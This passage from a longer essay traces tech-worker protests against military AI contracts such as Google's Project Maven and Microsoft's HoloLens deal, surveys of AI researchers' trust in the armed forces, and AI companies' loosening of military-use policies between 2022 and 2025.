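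The second demand was for a policy, and Google published its AI principles on 7 June. It promised not to design or deploy AI for:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- purposes that contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

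Google said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its principles were therefore much narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. They may not even have ruled out Maven, because injuring people is arguably not the main purpose of software that labels trucks in a video. Peter Asaro, who co-wrote the academics' letter, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that governments disagree about what the international norms on surveillance are. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

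### Why Google gave way

The small size of the contract can't fully explain Google's decision not to renew it. Press reports at the time put its initial value at $9 million or $15 million, while Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion. But napalm was also a tiny part of Dow Chemical's business, and Dow kept making it through three years of protest. Google also had more to lose than this one contract, because it hoped to win a far larger Pentagon deal for cloud computing.

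Google's critics were in a stronger position than Dow's. Students could embarrass Dow, but the company still filled its vacancies. The protesters at Google included engineers the company needed, at a time when AI specialists were scarce and rivals were eager to hire them. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described the company as hoping "to head off a rebellion". Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been "terrible for the company" (Boing Boing, *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018).

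In Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that staff had since lost influence. Layoffs had weakened them, she said, and Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many employees had learned about Maven on one of those lists, though as a participant she may overrate their importance.

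The protest did not stop Maven. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company he already knew, which built the map display he had wanted from Google. The military had likewise had another supplier of napalm after Dow withdrew. The public also learned less about Maven afterwards. According to Lawfare, the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the controversy.

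### Microsoft, Amazon and KAIST

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security clearances. Google might have lost the contract because of the missing clearances alone, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of the protesters' power.

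Microsoft stayed in the competition. Some of its employees published an open letter that quoted a Pentagon official's remark that JEDI was about "increasing the lethality of our department". They also asked workers at other companies to refuse the contract if Microsoft dropped it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that by taking part it could influence how the military used new technology. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal challenge by Amazon.

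In November 2018 Microsoft also won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. The following February a group of its employees demanded that the company withdraw. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote, objecting to helping "one country's government" become more lethal. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Dow's president had made much the same argument in defence of napalm in 1967.

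The phrase "one country's government" annoyed defence writers, but it suggests a motive other than cynicism. The Tech Workers Coalition used similar words in an April 2018 petition against Pentagon contracts, arguing that companies holding data from users around the world should not build offensive technology "for one country's military", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt*. An engineer from Bangalore working on a global product could object on these grounds to building weapons for any army, even an honest one.

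Amazon employees objected mainly to the company's work with the police and immigration authorities. In June 2018 they asked their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling face-recognition software to police forces and to stop hosting Palantir, which worked for the immigration service. Amazon continued both and kept bidding for JEDI.

The quickest success for protesters came in South Korea. In February 2018 the university KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a research centre for military AI at KAIST. In early April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention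 of building lethal autonomous weapons. Walsh's group called off the boycott within days, and the centre stayed open.

These outcomes depended partly on how much the protesters asked for. Shin could give his assurance without dropping any planned work, at least as he described it. Microsoft would have had to abandon contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars and disappoint a customer it had served for decades. It also had an easier way to deal with dissent. Manson notes that many companies placed government work in separate departments and let employees who disliked it work elsewhere. This was enough for employees who only wanted to avoid doing such work themselves.

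### The reply from generals and executives

In March 2019, General Dunford made his complaint about technology companies and China more specific, telling a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. He added that "direct" might be a better word. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was still working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity and other matters.

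Dunford had a fair point about the company, which had opened an AI research centre in Beijing while giving up Maven. His point applies less well to the protesters, who had not chosen to do business in China. Many of them objected to it, and in August 2018 about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter about the company's secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine.

In *The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy*, Hoffman (2019) made the same charge against the employees themselves. Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, argued that a "techno-moralist" minority was putting American troops at greater risk. He thought that without AI the United States would fight longer and less accurate wars against enemies with fewer scruples. This is a serious argument, because an analyst who misses a child in a video may contribute to that child's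 death. But his charge of hypocrisy applies only to people who would help China's armed forces while refusing to help America's, and he doesn't name anyone who would do so.

Hoffman also thought that the Pentagon's rules should reassure engineers. A 2012 directive required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which he took to mean that a person must decide when to use lethal force. But the directive did not require a person to approve each attack, and it allowed senior officials to authorise fully autonomous weapons, so engineers could still refuse the work even if they trusted the Pentagon to follow the directive.

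Bezos had warned in October 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir, went further the next summer and called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous". Both had money at stake, since Amazon was competing for the JEDI contract and Palantir had taken over part of Google's role in Maven.

### Was there a rift?

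Other officials thought the dispute was exaggerated. In 2018 Captain Sean Heritage of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, called it "really a non-story" (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). The unit's director, Michael Brown, said in July 2019 that coverage of Maven was "overblown" and that the ballot box was the place to express concern about weapons.

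The main evidence for this view came from Jack Poulson, a critic of the defence industry who had resigned from Google over the Chinese search engine. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) analysed public federal contracting records from January 2016 to July 2020. He ranked technology companies among the suppliers of 26 military, police and diplomatic agencies, and found that of the best-known firms, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to avoid major military and law-enforcement contracts. Much of the business passed through intermediaries. He found 6,860 subcontracts involving Microsoft products, 477 involving Amazon's and 384 involving Google's.

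Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* (2020) objected that Poulson had not compared the sums with the companies' revenues. Microsoft's federal contracts, at $100 million to $500 million a year, were less than 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Poulson had a good reason to use ranks rather than dollars, because the records give several values for each contract. The original JEDI award appears as both zero, the amount the government had committed, and $10 billion, the most it might spend. Still, the criticism is fair, because a company can sell to the Pentagon without caring much about the business. Acquisition Talk, like Olney, thought the divide was economic. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw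 the Pentagon as an attractive customer but were put off by its contract rules.

Poulson's data have two bigger weaknesses as evidence about cynicism. They combine four and a half years, so they can't show whether anything changed after the protest. They also describe what companies sold, which included thousands of orders for ordinary software such as Windows. An engineer who hated the Pentagon may have worked for one of its larger suppliers without knowing that it was a supplier. Breaking Defense (2020) observed that subcontracting makes a company's military work seem further from its ordinary business than it is.

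### How much a petition can show

At least 4,000 people at Google objected strongly enough to sign the letter to their employer. Hoffman treated the other 95% or so as if they disagreed with it, but nobody had asked them. Some presumably supported Maven. Others may have agreed with the letter but feared for their careers, or may never have seen it. When Google staff circulated a similar letter in 2026, a researcher at Google DeepMind told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues did not know it existed. The share of opponents in 2018 could have been anywhere from 6% to a large majority.

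The number of signatures also depends on how a petition spreads. The Tech Workers Coalition's appeal to the whole industry had only 199 signatures a few days after its launch, when the Google letter had more than 3,000. Google's staff shared an employer, a grievance and a set of mailing lists, so the appeal's low count does not show that technology workers outside Google hardly cared.

A petition also cannot separate people's reasons for signing. The Google letter demanded that the company cancel one contract and promise never to build warfare technology, so someone who cared only about drone strikes had to sign both demands or neither. A pacifist, a Pakistani engineer with relatives near the drone strikes and a shareholder worried about the brand would each have added one name. The letter did not count opponents either, whereas the American Mathematical Society's ballot on missile defence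 had counted the members who voted no. Estimating what AI professionals in general thought of the Pentagon required surveying a sample of them that included people who would never sign a petition.

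## What surveys show about engineers and the public

Between September 2019 and April 2021, three research teams surveyed AI researchers and software engineers about military AI. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used LinkedIn profiles to find people with AI skills at American AI companies. RAND, a non-profit research institute, based its 2022 report *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* on the largest of the three surveys.

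| Survey | When | Whom it sampled | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | AI researchers worldwide | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | People with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Software engineers at three Silicon Valley companies and at defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments | 1,178 | 1.1% |

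The U.S. Department of Defense paid for RAND's survey, partly because of the protest against Project Maven. In *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, its application for permission to run the survey, the department complained that most writing on the supposed divide relied on the writers' preconceptions or on anecdotes about individual engineers. That criticism was fair to Joyner and Bernius, for example.

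All three teams finished their surveys before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November. The results are evidence of what engineers thought around 2020, and some of those engineers have probably changed their minds since.

### Trust in the armed forces

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that various organisations were in a position to shape advanced AI, and how far they would trust each one to do so in the public's best interests. The scale ran from 0 ("no trust at all") through 1 ("not too much") and 2 ("a fair amount") to 3 ("a great deal"). They compared the averages with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults:

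| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US military | 0.73 | 1.56 | −0.83 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 | −0.34 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 | −0.20 |
| The US government | 0.94 | 1.05 | −0.11 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 | +0.15 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 | +0.17 |
| The United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 | +0.68 |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 | +0.77 |

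The military figure comes only from researchers working in the United States, and only 56 of them rated the military, because each respondent saw just five organisations from a long list. Even so, sampling error could change the gap by only about 0.2 in either direction, so it would still be at least 0.6.

The difference in question wording may have slightly widened the gap between researchers and the public. The public rated its confidence in the military to "develop" AI, while the researchers' question was about shaping both its development and its use. When the pollsters asked the public about the same companies using each word, ratings were roughly 0.1 to 0.3 higher for "develop" than for "manage". Even if that full difference applied to the military, the researchers' ratings would still be well below the public's.

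The public was not especially enthusiastic either. It gave the military a score of 1.56, level with university researchers at the top of the list but short of "a fair amount" of trust. People who tell Gallup they have confidence in the military may not want it to steer a new technology.

The researchers trusted the United Nations and scientific organisations far more than the public did, and Google and Microsoft slightly more, which suggests they were not cynical about institutions in general. They trusted Facebook even less than they trusted the military.

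Explanations that start with Americans losing trust in their military during the Vietnam War do not easily account for the scores from other countries. Researchers working outside the United States rated the military of the country where they worked at 0.83, almost as low as the American figure, and that country's government at 1.33. Many of the researchers in America had also grown up elsewhere. About 54% of all respondents worked in North America, but only 27% had taken their first degree there.

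Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different sample. On the same 0-to-3 scale, their 75 respondents trusted the US military less than the public did, but trusted the US government slightly more. About 31% said the government could be trusted to do what is right most or all of the time, above the national average. Yet most rated the US Navy favourably, and a majority also liked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Like the people in Procter & Gamble's wording test of 1975, these engineers may have thought better of the services than of their leaders, and could like the navy while doubting that the military should decide how AI develops.

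RAND's respondents also distrusted elected officials and the heads of federal agencies, and they trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little, according to the key findings reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a page from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF.

AI researchers trusted the military less than the public did, at least on AI. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from being an AI researcher, because the public sample included people of every age and level of education, and American graduates have long had less confidence in the military than people who didn't finish high school. A fairer comparison would be with other graduates of the same age, nationality and politics as the researchers.

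Politics may have affected these results a good deal. Donald Trump was president when Zhang's and Aiken's respondents answered, and Burbach had found that Democrats have less confidence in the military under a Republican president. Zhang and colleagues broke down their results by gender, education and workplace, but not by party. RAND collected responses both before and after the change of president in January 2021. Nobody had asked AI researchers the same trust question in earlier decades, so the gap can't show that their trust ever fell.

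### From supply lines to autonomous weapons

The researchers who distrusted the military were still willing to see their colleagues help it with some kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their country working on three kinds of system. About 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, the questionnaire's term for fully autonomous weapons. By comparison, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on logistics algorithms for the military. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average was −1.3 for weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics.

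The logistics result is the most useful for testing the cynicism claim. The question described algorithms that could help the military store, buy and transport "weapons and food". Someone who expected the armed forces to act from bad motives should have objected to helping them deliver weapons more efficiently. But the average respondent leaned slightly towards support, although the 6% may still have been cynical.

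Opposition to autonomous weapons also appeared intense. Zhang and colleagues asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up the work, and 75% said they would avoid the project, while 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Of everyone who answered about autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and a quarter said they would speak out publicly. These answers are better evidence of how strongly people felt than of how many would resign. Only a tiny share of the people who signed Google's letter resigned over Maven, although Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon and threatening to resign is easier than resigning.

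After employee protests, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. Among researchers surveyed, 59% supported the decision, 9% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The question mentioned that employees had voiced ethical concerns but gave no argument for renewing the contract, which may have biased the answers somewhat. The survey also covered researchers in general, so the views of most Google employees, who did not protest, are still unknown.

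Company staff seemed more comfortable with defence work when Aiken and colleagues asked about it without naming a use. About 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 39% felt neutral and 24% felt negative. Aiken and colleagues also cite a 2019 BuzzFeed News survey in which 59% of technology workers agreed that technology companies should work with the government on military projects, though BuzzFeed disclosed little about how it found respondents.

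Aiken and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they described a hypothetical Pentagon contract to each respondent and varied its purpose. 86% were willing to work on the project when it would predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42% when it would support American combat. The combat project involved augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, rather than a weapon, much like the HoloLens contract that some Microsoft employees had protested the year before.

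These percentages are imprecise because the groups were small. Only 19 people read about the American battlefield project, so 42% means 8 people, and one different answer would have moved the figure by about 5 points. Even if the 19 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for all such professionals would run from about 23% to 64%. The 86% was 18 people out of 21, with an interval of about 65% to 95%. The 44-point gap between the two projects could be as small as 14 points or as large as 65. The gap is probably real, since a second pair of projects involving American allies also contributed to the finding that people preferred humanitarian work, but the 42% is too imprecise to quote as the share of engineers who would help soldiers fight.

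RAND's team surveyed far more people and asked how comfortable they would be with the use of AI in many more scenarios, which differed in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and human oversight. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two American surveys, reports that respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of protective and non-battlefield uses. The group included auditing accounts and improving supply chains, but also using force to intercept unmanned weapons. About a third of the engineers at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, and 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal force that no person supervised.

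CSET distinguishes comfort, which RAND measured, from willingness, which CSET calls behaviour. The two do differ, since an engineer may be glad that somebody builds missile defences and still prefer to work on maps. But willingness to join a hypothetical project is not behaviour, and both surveys recorded only what people said.

The nearest thing to a matched comparison suggests that engineers had not drifted far from ordinary Americans, despite RAND's 71%. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to manage various AI issues, including developing treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers rated this 2.47 and the American public 2.58, a difference within sampling error. More recently, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that 79% of Americans want a person always to make the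 final decision on lethal force. There is no good evidence of a large gap between engineers and the public on fully autonomous weapons. On lethal systems that a person controls, the two groups were not asked the same question.

### Soldiers and security officials

Members of the armed forces make some of the same distinctions. American service members surveyed for the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* were more willing to trust an AI system when it was not lethal, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified a target. Soldiers have a personal reason to care about misidentification, because a machine that mistakes its target may hit their own side. Since they chose to serve, their wariness of autonomous weapons is unlikely to come from contempt for the military, and engineers with the same preferences need not feel contempt for it either.

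Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that officers may endorse systems they don't trust, and considers this a serious problem. Similarly, a researcher who distrusts the Pentagon could presumably still take its contract, so the engineers' low trust scores don't necessarily mean they would refuse military work.

The views of national security officials could also help separate distrust of AI from distrust of the military. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI in military, intelligence and cyber work. Mauro writes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey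 asked them to weigh dangers such as losing control of advanced AI against the strategic case for using it. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, supported the survey, so the wording of its questions deserves particular scrutiny.

### The reasons engineers gave

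Aiken and colleagues asked respondents for the most convincing reason not to work on a Pentagon AI project, and about 59% wrote something about causing harm. The question went to everyone who took that part of the survey, including people who would happily have done the work, so the 59% is not the share of refusers who refused because of harm. When asked for the most convincing reason to do the work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for the country.

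"Harm" covered several different objections. One respondent worried about work that "may directly result in the death of other human beings", which sounds like a principled objection, or close to one. Another feared "DOD stakeholders who don't understand the potential and limits of AI", which is a doubt about competence. A third had a strong impression that much of the department's work was "basically pointless murder", the closest any published answer came to cynicism. A fourth, asked what would make defence work more attractive, wanted a "more trustworthy administration", so an election could resolve that objection.

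Respondents could also pick drawbacks from a list. The most common choice was discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the work, and far fewer people chose disagreement with its mission. People who felt negative about defence work chose both much more often than those who felt positive, who were more bothered by security clearances and by projects without enough resources. Only one of the 17 people in the negative group (6%) chose either of these.

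That contrast is relevant to whether the rift was economic or moral. Olney and Bowne had stressed money and contract rules. Paperwork may well put off engineers who would otherwise like to work with the Pentagon, but simplifying it would not win over someone who objects to how the military would use the results. The negative group had just 17 people, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Among those who felt positive, 40% said increased threats from foreign adversaries would make them more willing, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. The negative group was more interested in administrative or non-combat work, which 45% said would make them more willing. Both groups most often chose global benefit, such as humanitarian relief.

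In February 2020, just before the survey, the Pentagon adopted a set of ethical principles for AI. Two-thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After the researchers supplied a link, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and almost all the others said they were now more willing. Some of those who did not change may have dismissed the principles as public relations, but others were already willing.

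The surveys offer little support for the idea that engineers lacked a sense of duty. Just under half of Aiken's respondents named civic duty as a personally compelling benefit of defence work. It was the only benefit on which the positive and negative groups did not differ significantly, though with so few people a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, did find the two cultures furthest apart on "Sense of Duty", but they compared the language of official documents. A software company has little reason to mention duty on its careers page, so the omission does not show whether its programmers feel any.

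### Rivalry with China

General Dunford and other critics had accused technology companies of neglecting the threat from China. Researchers did seem less concerned than the public. When Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to reduce the risks of US–China competition over AI, researchers rated it 1.77 out of 3 on average, and the public rated it 2.52. The gap was less than half as large on each of the other 12 issues in the survey's list.

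This result is harder to interpret because the question was about managing competition, so an American who wanted to beat China and one who wanted an agreement with it could both have called the issue very important. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could do much by managing them carefully. Ratings also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree, from 2.26 for China to 1.90 for the United States and 1.59 for Europe, but the Chinese group had only 17 people.

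RAND asked about these views more directly. More than 75% of each group of respondents, including the Silicon Valley engineers, considered China and Russia serious threats to the United States. Nearly 90% of participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. Most respondents therefore appear to regard armies as legitimate.

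AI researchers in America trusted the Chinese military less than the American one to shape AI in the public interest. They gave it 0.30, less than half the American military's score, so it is unlikely that many of them were hypocrites of the kind Hoffman described.

### Who answered, and who did not

Aiken and colleagues received only 160 answers to about 4,000 invitations, so the true share with negative views of defence work depends mostly on the people who did not reply. If half of them felt negative, the true share would be about 49%, double the published 24%. If only a tenth did, it would be about 11%. The respondents resembled AI professionals in those cities by location and size of employer, which is somewhat reassuring but does not show that they held similar opinions.

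CSET's later comparison of the surveys adds to the uncertainty by giving 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%, which would imply nearly 12,000 invitations. The original report explains its sampling in detail, so its figures are probably correct.

Engineers hostile to the Pentagon may have ignored the survey, or they may have answered it because they wanted to complain. Aiken and colleagues tried to find out whether the topic put people off by removing the words about defence and security from some invitations. The response rate hardly changed, but each trial round went to only 300 people and produced between 9 and 18 answers, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The few people who explained why they declined mostly said they had no time, had no opinion, felt uncomfortable or had received the survey by mistake.

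RAND's recruiting was more likely to put off sceptics. The invitation disclosed that the Defense Department was funding the survey and would have access to the answers. This was honest, but it gave anyone who feared government surveillance a reason not to reply. RAND also offered no payment. In its application, the Pentagon had planned for 4,000 responses, 3,000 from software engineers and 1,000 from the defence industry. RAND received 1,178, a response rate of 1.1%, so it must have sent more than 100,000 invitations. A large sample doesn't correct this bias, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the kind of people who reply.

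Of the three surveys, Zhang's is the least likely to be skewed by who chose to respond. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card, and other parts of the questionnaire covered forecasts of AI progress and plans to migrate, so feelings about the military are less likely to have affected who answered. Zhang and colleagues also looked up the careers of 446 people who had not responded. Those who did respond were more likely to work in universities (80% compared with 68%) and had less influential publication records. Views on the military uses of AI were broadly similar in universities and companies, so the overrepresentation of academics probably did not distort the results much. This survey also had a link to the Pentagon, whose social science programme, the Minerva Research Initiative, provided part of the money.

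### Familiarity with the Pentagon

Respondents who knew more about the Pentagon tended to be more positive about working for it. In Aiken's survey, people who said they had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more positive than those who had not, especially if they had worked on a defence project themselves. People who knew about particular military AI projects were also more positive. If familiarity leads to approval, the Pentagon would benefit from more contact with engineers, and RAND did recommend more meetings between them and officers.

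The survey can't show that this would work, because the influence could easily run the other way. Engineers who already approve of the military are more likely to take defence jobs and to read about its projects. Consistent with this, some of Aiken's respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected their decisions about where to work.

Aiken and colleagues found from federal records that about 63% of respondents worked for companies that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. These respondents were no more positive than the others, which makes the effect of contact look weaker. Only self-reported experience was associated with approval. Aiken and colleagues suggest that many employees do not know about their company's contracts and so cannot be influenced by them, which is plausible in a firm with tens of thousands of staff. It is also possible that people who like the Pentagon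 are more likely to notice and remember its contracts. Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying the same engineers before and after they joined a defence project, ideally with some assigned to it at random.

RAND's comparison with defence contractors also suggests that contact with the military is not the main influence on engineers' views of military AI. Almost 20% of the contractors' software engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the engineers from Silicon Valley, and the contractors' engineers deal with the military as a customer every day. Even so, according to ExecutiveGov (2022), RAND found more similarities in the two groups' attitudes and no unbridgeable gap between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

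## Technology companies return to defence work, 2022 to 2025

In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The contract replaced JEDI, an earlier cloud deal that Google had stopped competing for in 2018. Over the next three years most of the leading American AI companies loosened their rules against military work, and by July 2025 four of them had Pentagon contracts for their most advanced models.

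### Why the companies came back

Founders of defence start-ups often credit the war in Ukraine with bringing technology companies back to defence work. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, which makes drones and autonomous weapons, says in Freethink's *How AI is rewriting Silicon Valley’s relationship with the Pentagon* that Russia's invasion disproved the idea that "economic ties alone could maintain peace and prosperity". The war also gave engineers a sympathetic example of military technology in use, because Ukraine was defending itself and relied heavily on commercial drones and software.

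Russia's invasion of Ukraine can't have started the return, however. Google was already preparing to bid for the new cloud contract in November 2021, three months earlier, and Anduril dates from 2017. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, complained in 2023 that America's best technology companies "refuse to work with the military", but Poulson's contracting records had shown by 2020 that most of the famous ones did such work. The way companies talked about military work changed more than their willingness to do it. Fang, in *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, contrasts the quiet contracts of the 2000s and 2010s with the open pride of recent years.

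General Dunford had already used the argument about China against Google in 2019, without winning over the staff. By 2024 the companies were making it themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Donald Trump's election victory that November with a message about keeping America's lead in AI. Fang considers the talk of an arms race convenient for companies that want to build without restraint. It may still be partly true, since China's armed forces were investing heavily in AI.

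Venture capitalists were also moving into defence. Y Combinator, an early investor in Airbnb and Reddit, backed its first weapons company, a maker of cheap anti-ship missiles, in August 2024. Investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion in 2025. Fang cites figures from the data firm Crunchbase that put venture investment in American defence start-ups at about $3 billion in 2024, more than ten times the 2019 level. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites much higher totals from PitchBook, another data firm, of about $27 billion for 2024 and $49 billion for 2025. The two firms must define defence technology very differently, so neither total means much alone, but both firms' figures show steep growth.

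The Pentagon had also become easier to sell to. In its defence authorisation act for 2016, Congress let the department move a successful prototype straight into production under an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from the standard contracting rules. The department made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, and that year's were worth $18 billion. Olney and Bowne had blamed contract rules for much of the rift, and companies returned as more awards avoided those rules, which fits their view. This is only weak evidence, because the war and the venture capital arrived in the same years and could also explain the return.

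The cost of building AI only partly explains why technology companies returned to defence work. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. A Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling would cover at most 0.04% of that. But companies that spend on this scale need the government's goodwill over electricity, chip exports and regulation, and military work is one way to earn it. High costs may also lead companies to compromise on other principles. Fang reports that in July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He told staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

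### What the companies changed in their rules

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Dropped "military and warfare"; still barred customers from using its service to "develop or use weapons" |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | A general usage policy that restricted intelligence work, weapons and cyberattacks | Let selected agencies use its model Claude for foreign intelligence analysis; kept the ban on designing or using weapons |
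| 4 November 2024 | Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | Exempted American defence agencies and their contractors |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Deleted its list of applications it would not pursue |

An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024). Lucy Suchman, who had criticised Strategic Computing in 1984 and Project Maven in 2018, thought the new wording of OpenAI's policy would let the company support military operations if it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. Within a year OpenAI had agreed to help Anduril improve defences against drones. The Washington Post reported that some employees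 questioned the deal on internal message boards, although most of the engineers RAND surveyed had been comfortable with using force to intercept unmanned weapons.

The exceptions Anthropic listed in *Expanding access to Claude for government* included giving warning of possible military activities, so that diplomats had time to prevent them. Five months later, the company joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to defence agencies on a system cleared for secret information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

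Meta kept its general ban on military use but made exceptions. Mobile World Live reported that these also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, gave examples of permitted uses, ranging from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and finding an adversary's vulnerabilities. He also argued that American models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did. Three days before Clegg's article, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Because anyone could download Llama, Meta's ban mainly restrained those who chose to obey it.

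Google made the biggest change. Its old *AI Principles* listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. The revision removed the specific refusals on weapons and surveillance, though in the post announcing it, *Responsible AI*, Google still promised to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the replacement text, which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". An employee who could once have shown that a weapon broke Google's promise would now have to argue about what oversight is appropriate.

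On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts were for "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with less human direction. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's deal, first announced in June, covered "warfighting and enterprise domains". The full $800 million, even if spent in one year, would be less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion.

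### Karp and Zamiska's case for defence work

Palantir's chief executive and its head of corporate affairs turned the new attitude into a political philosophy. Karp and Zamiska (2025), in *The Technological Republic*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and the American state once worked together on great national projects, including the atomic bomb and the internet.
2. The state retreated and left innovation to the market. Silicon Valley's talent went into advertising, shopping and social media, and many founders came to see the United States as "a dying empire" that should not delay their own rise.
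3. The industry owes its success to the country it neglected, because it could not have flourished without the individual rights that took their modern form in the West.
4. AI, including future swarms of autonomous robots, threatens to upend the global order, and the West's advantage over its adversaries is fragile.
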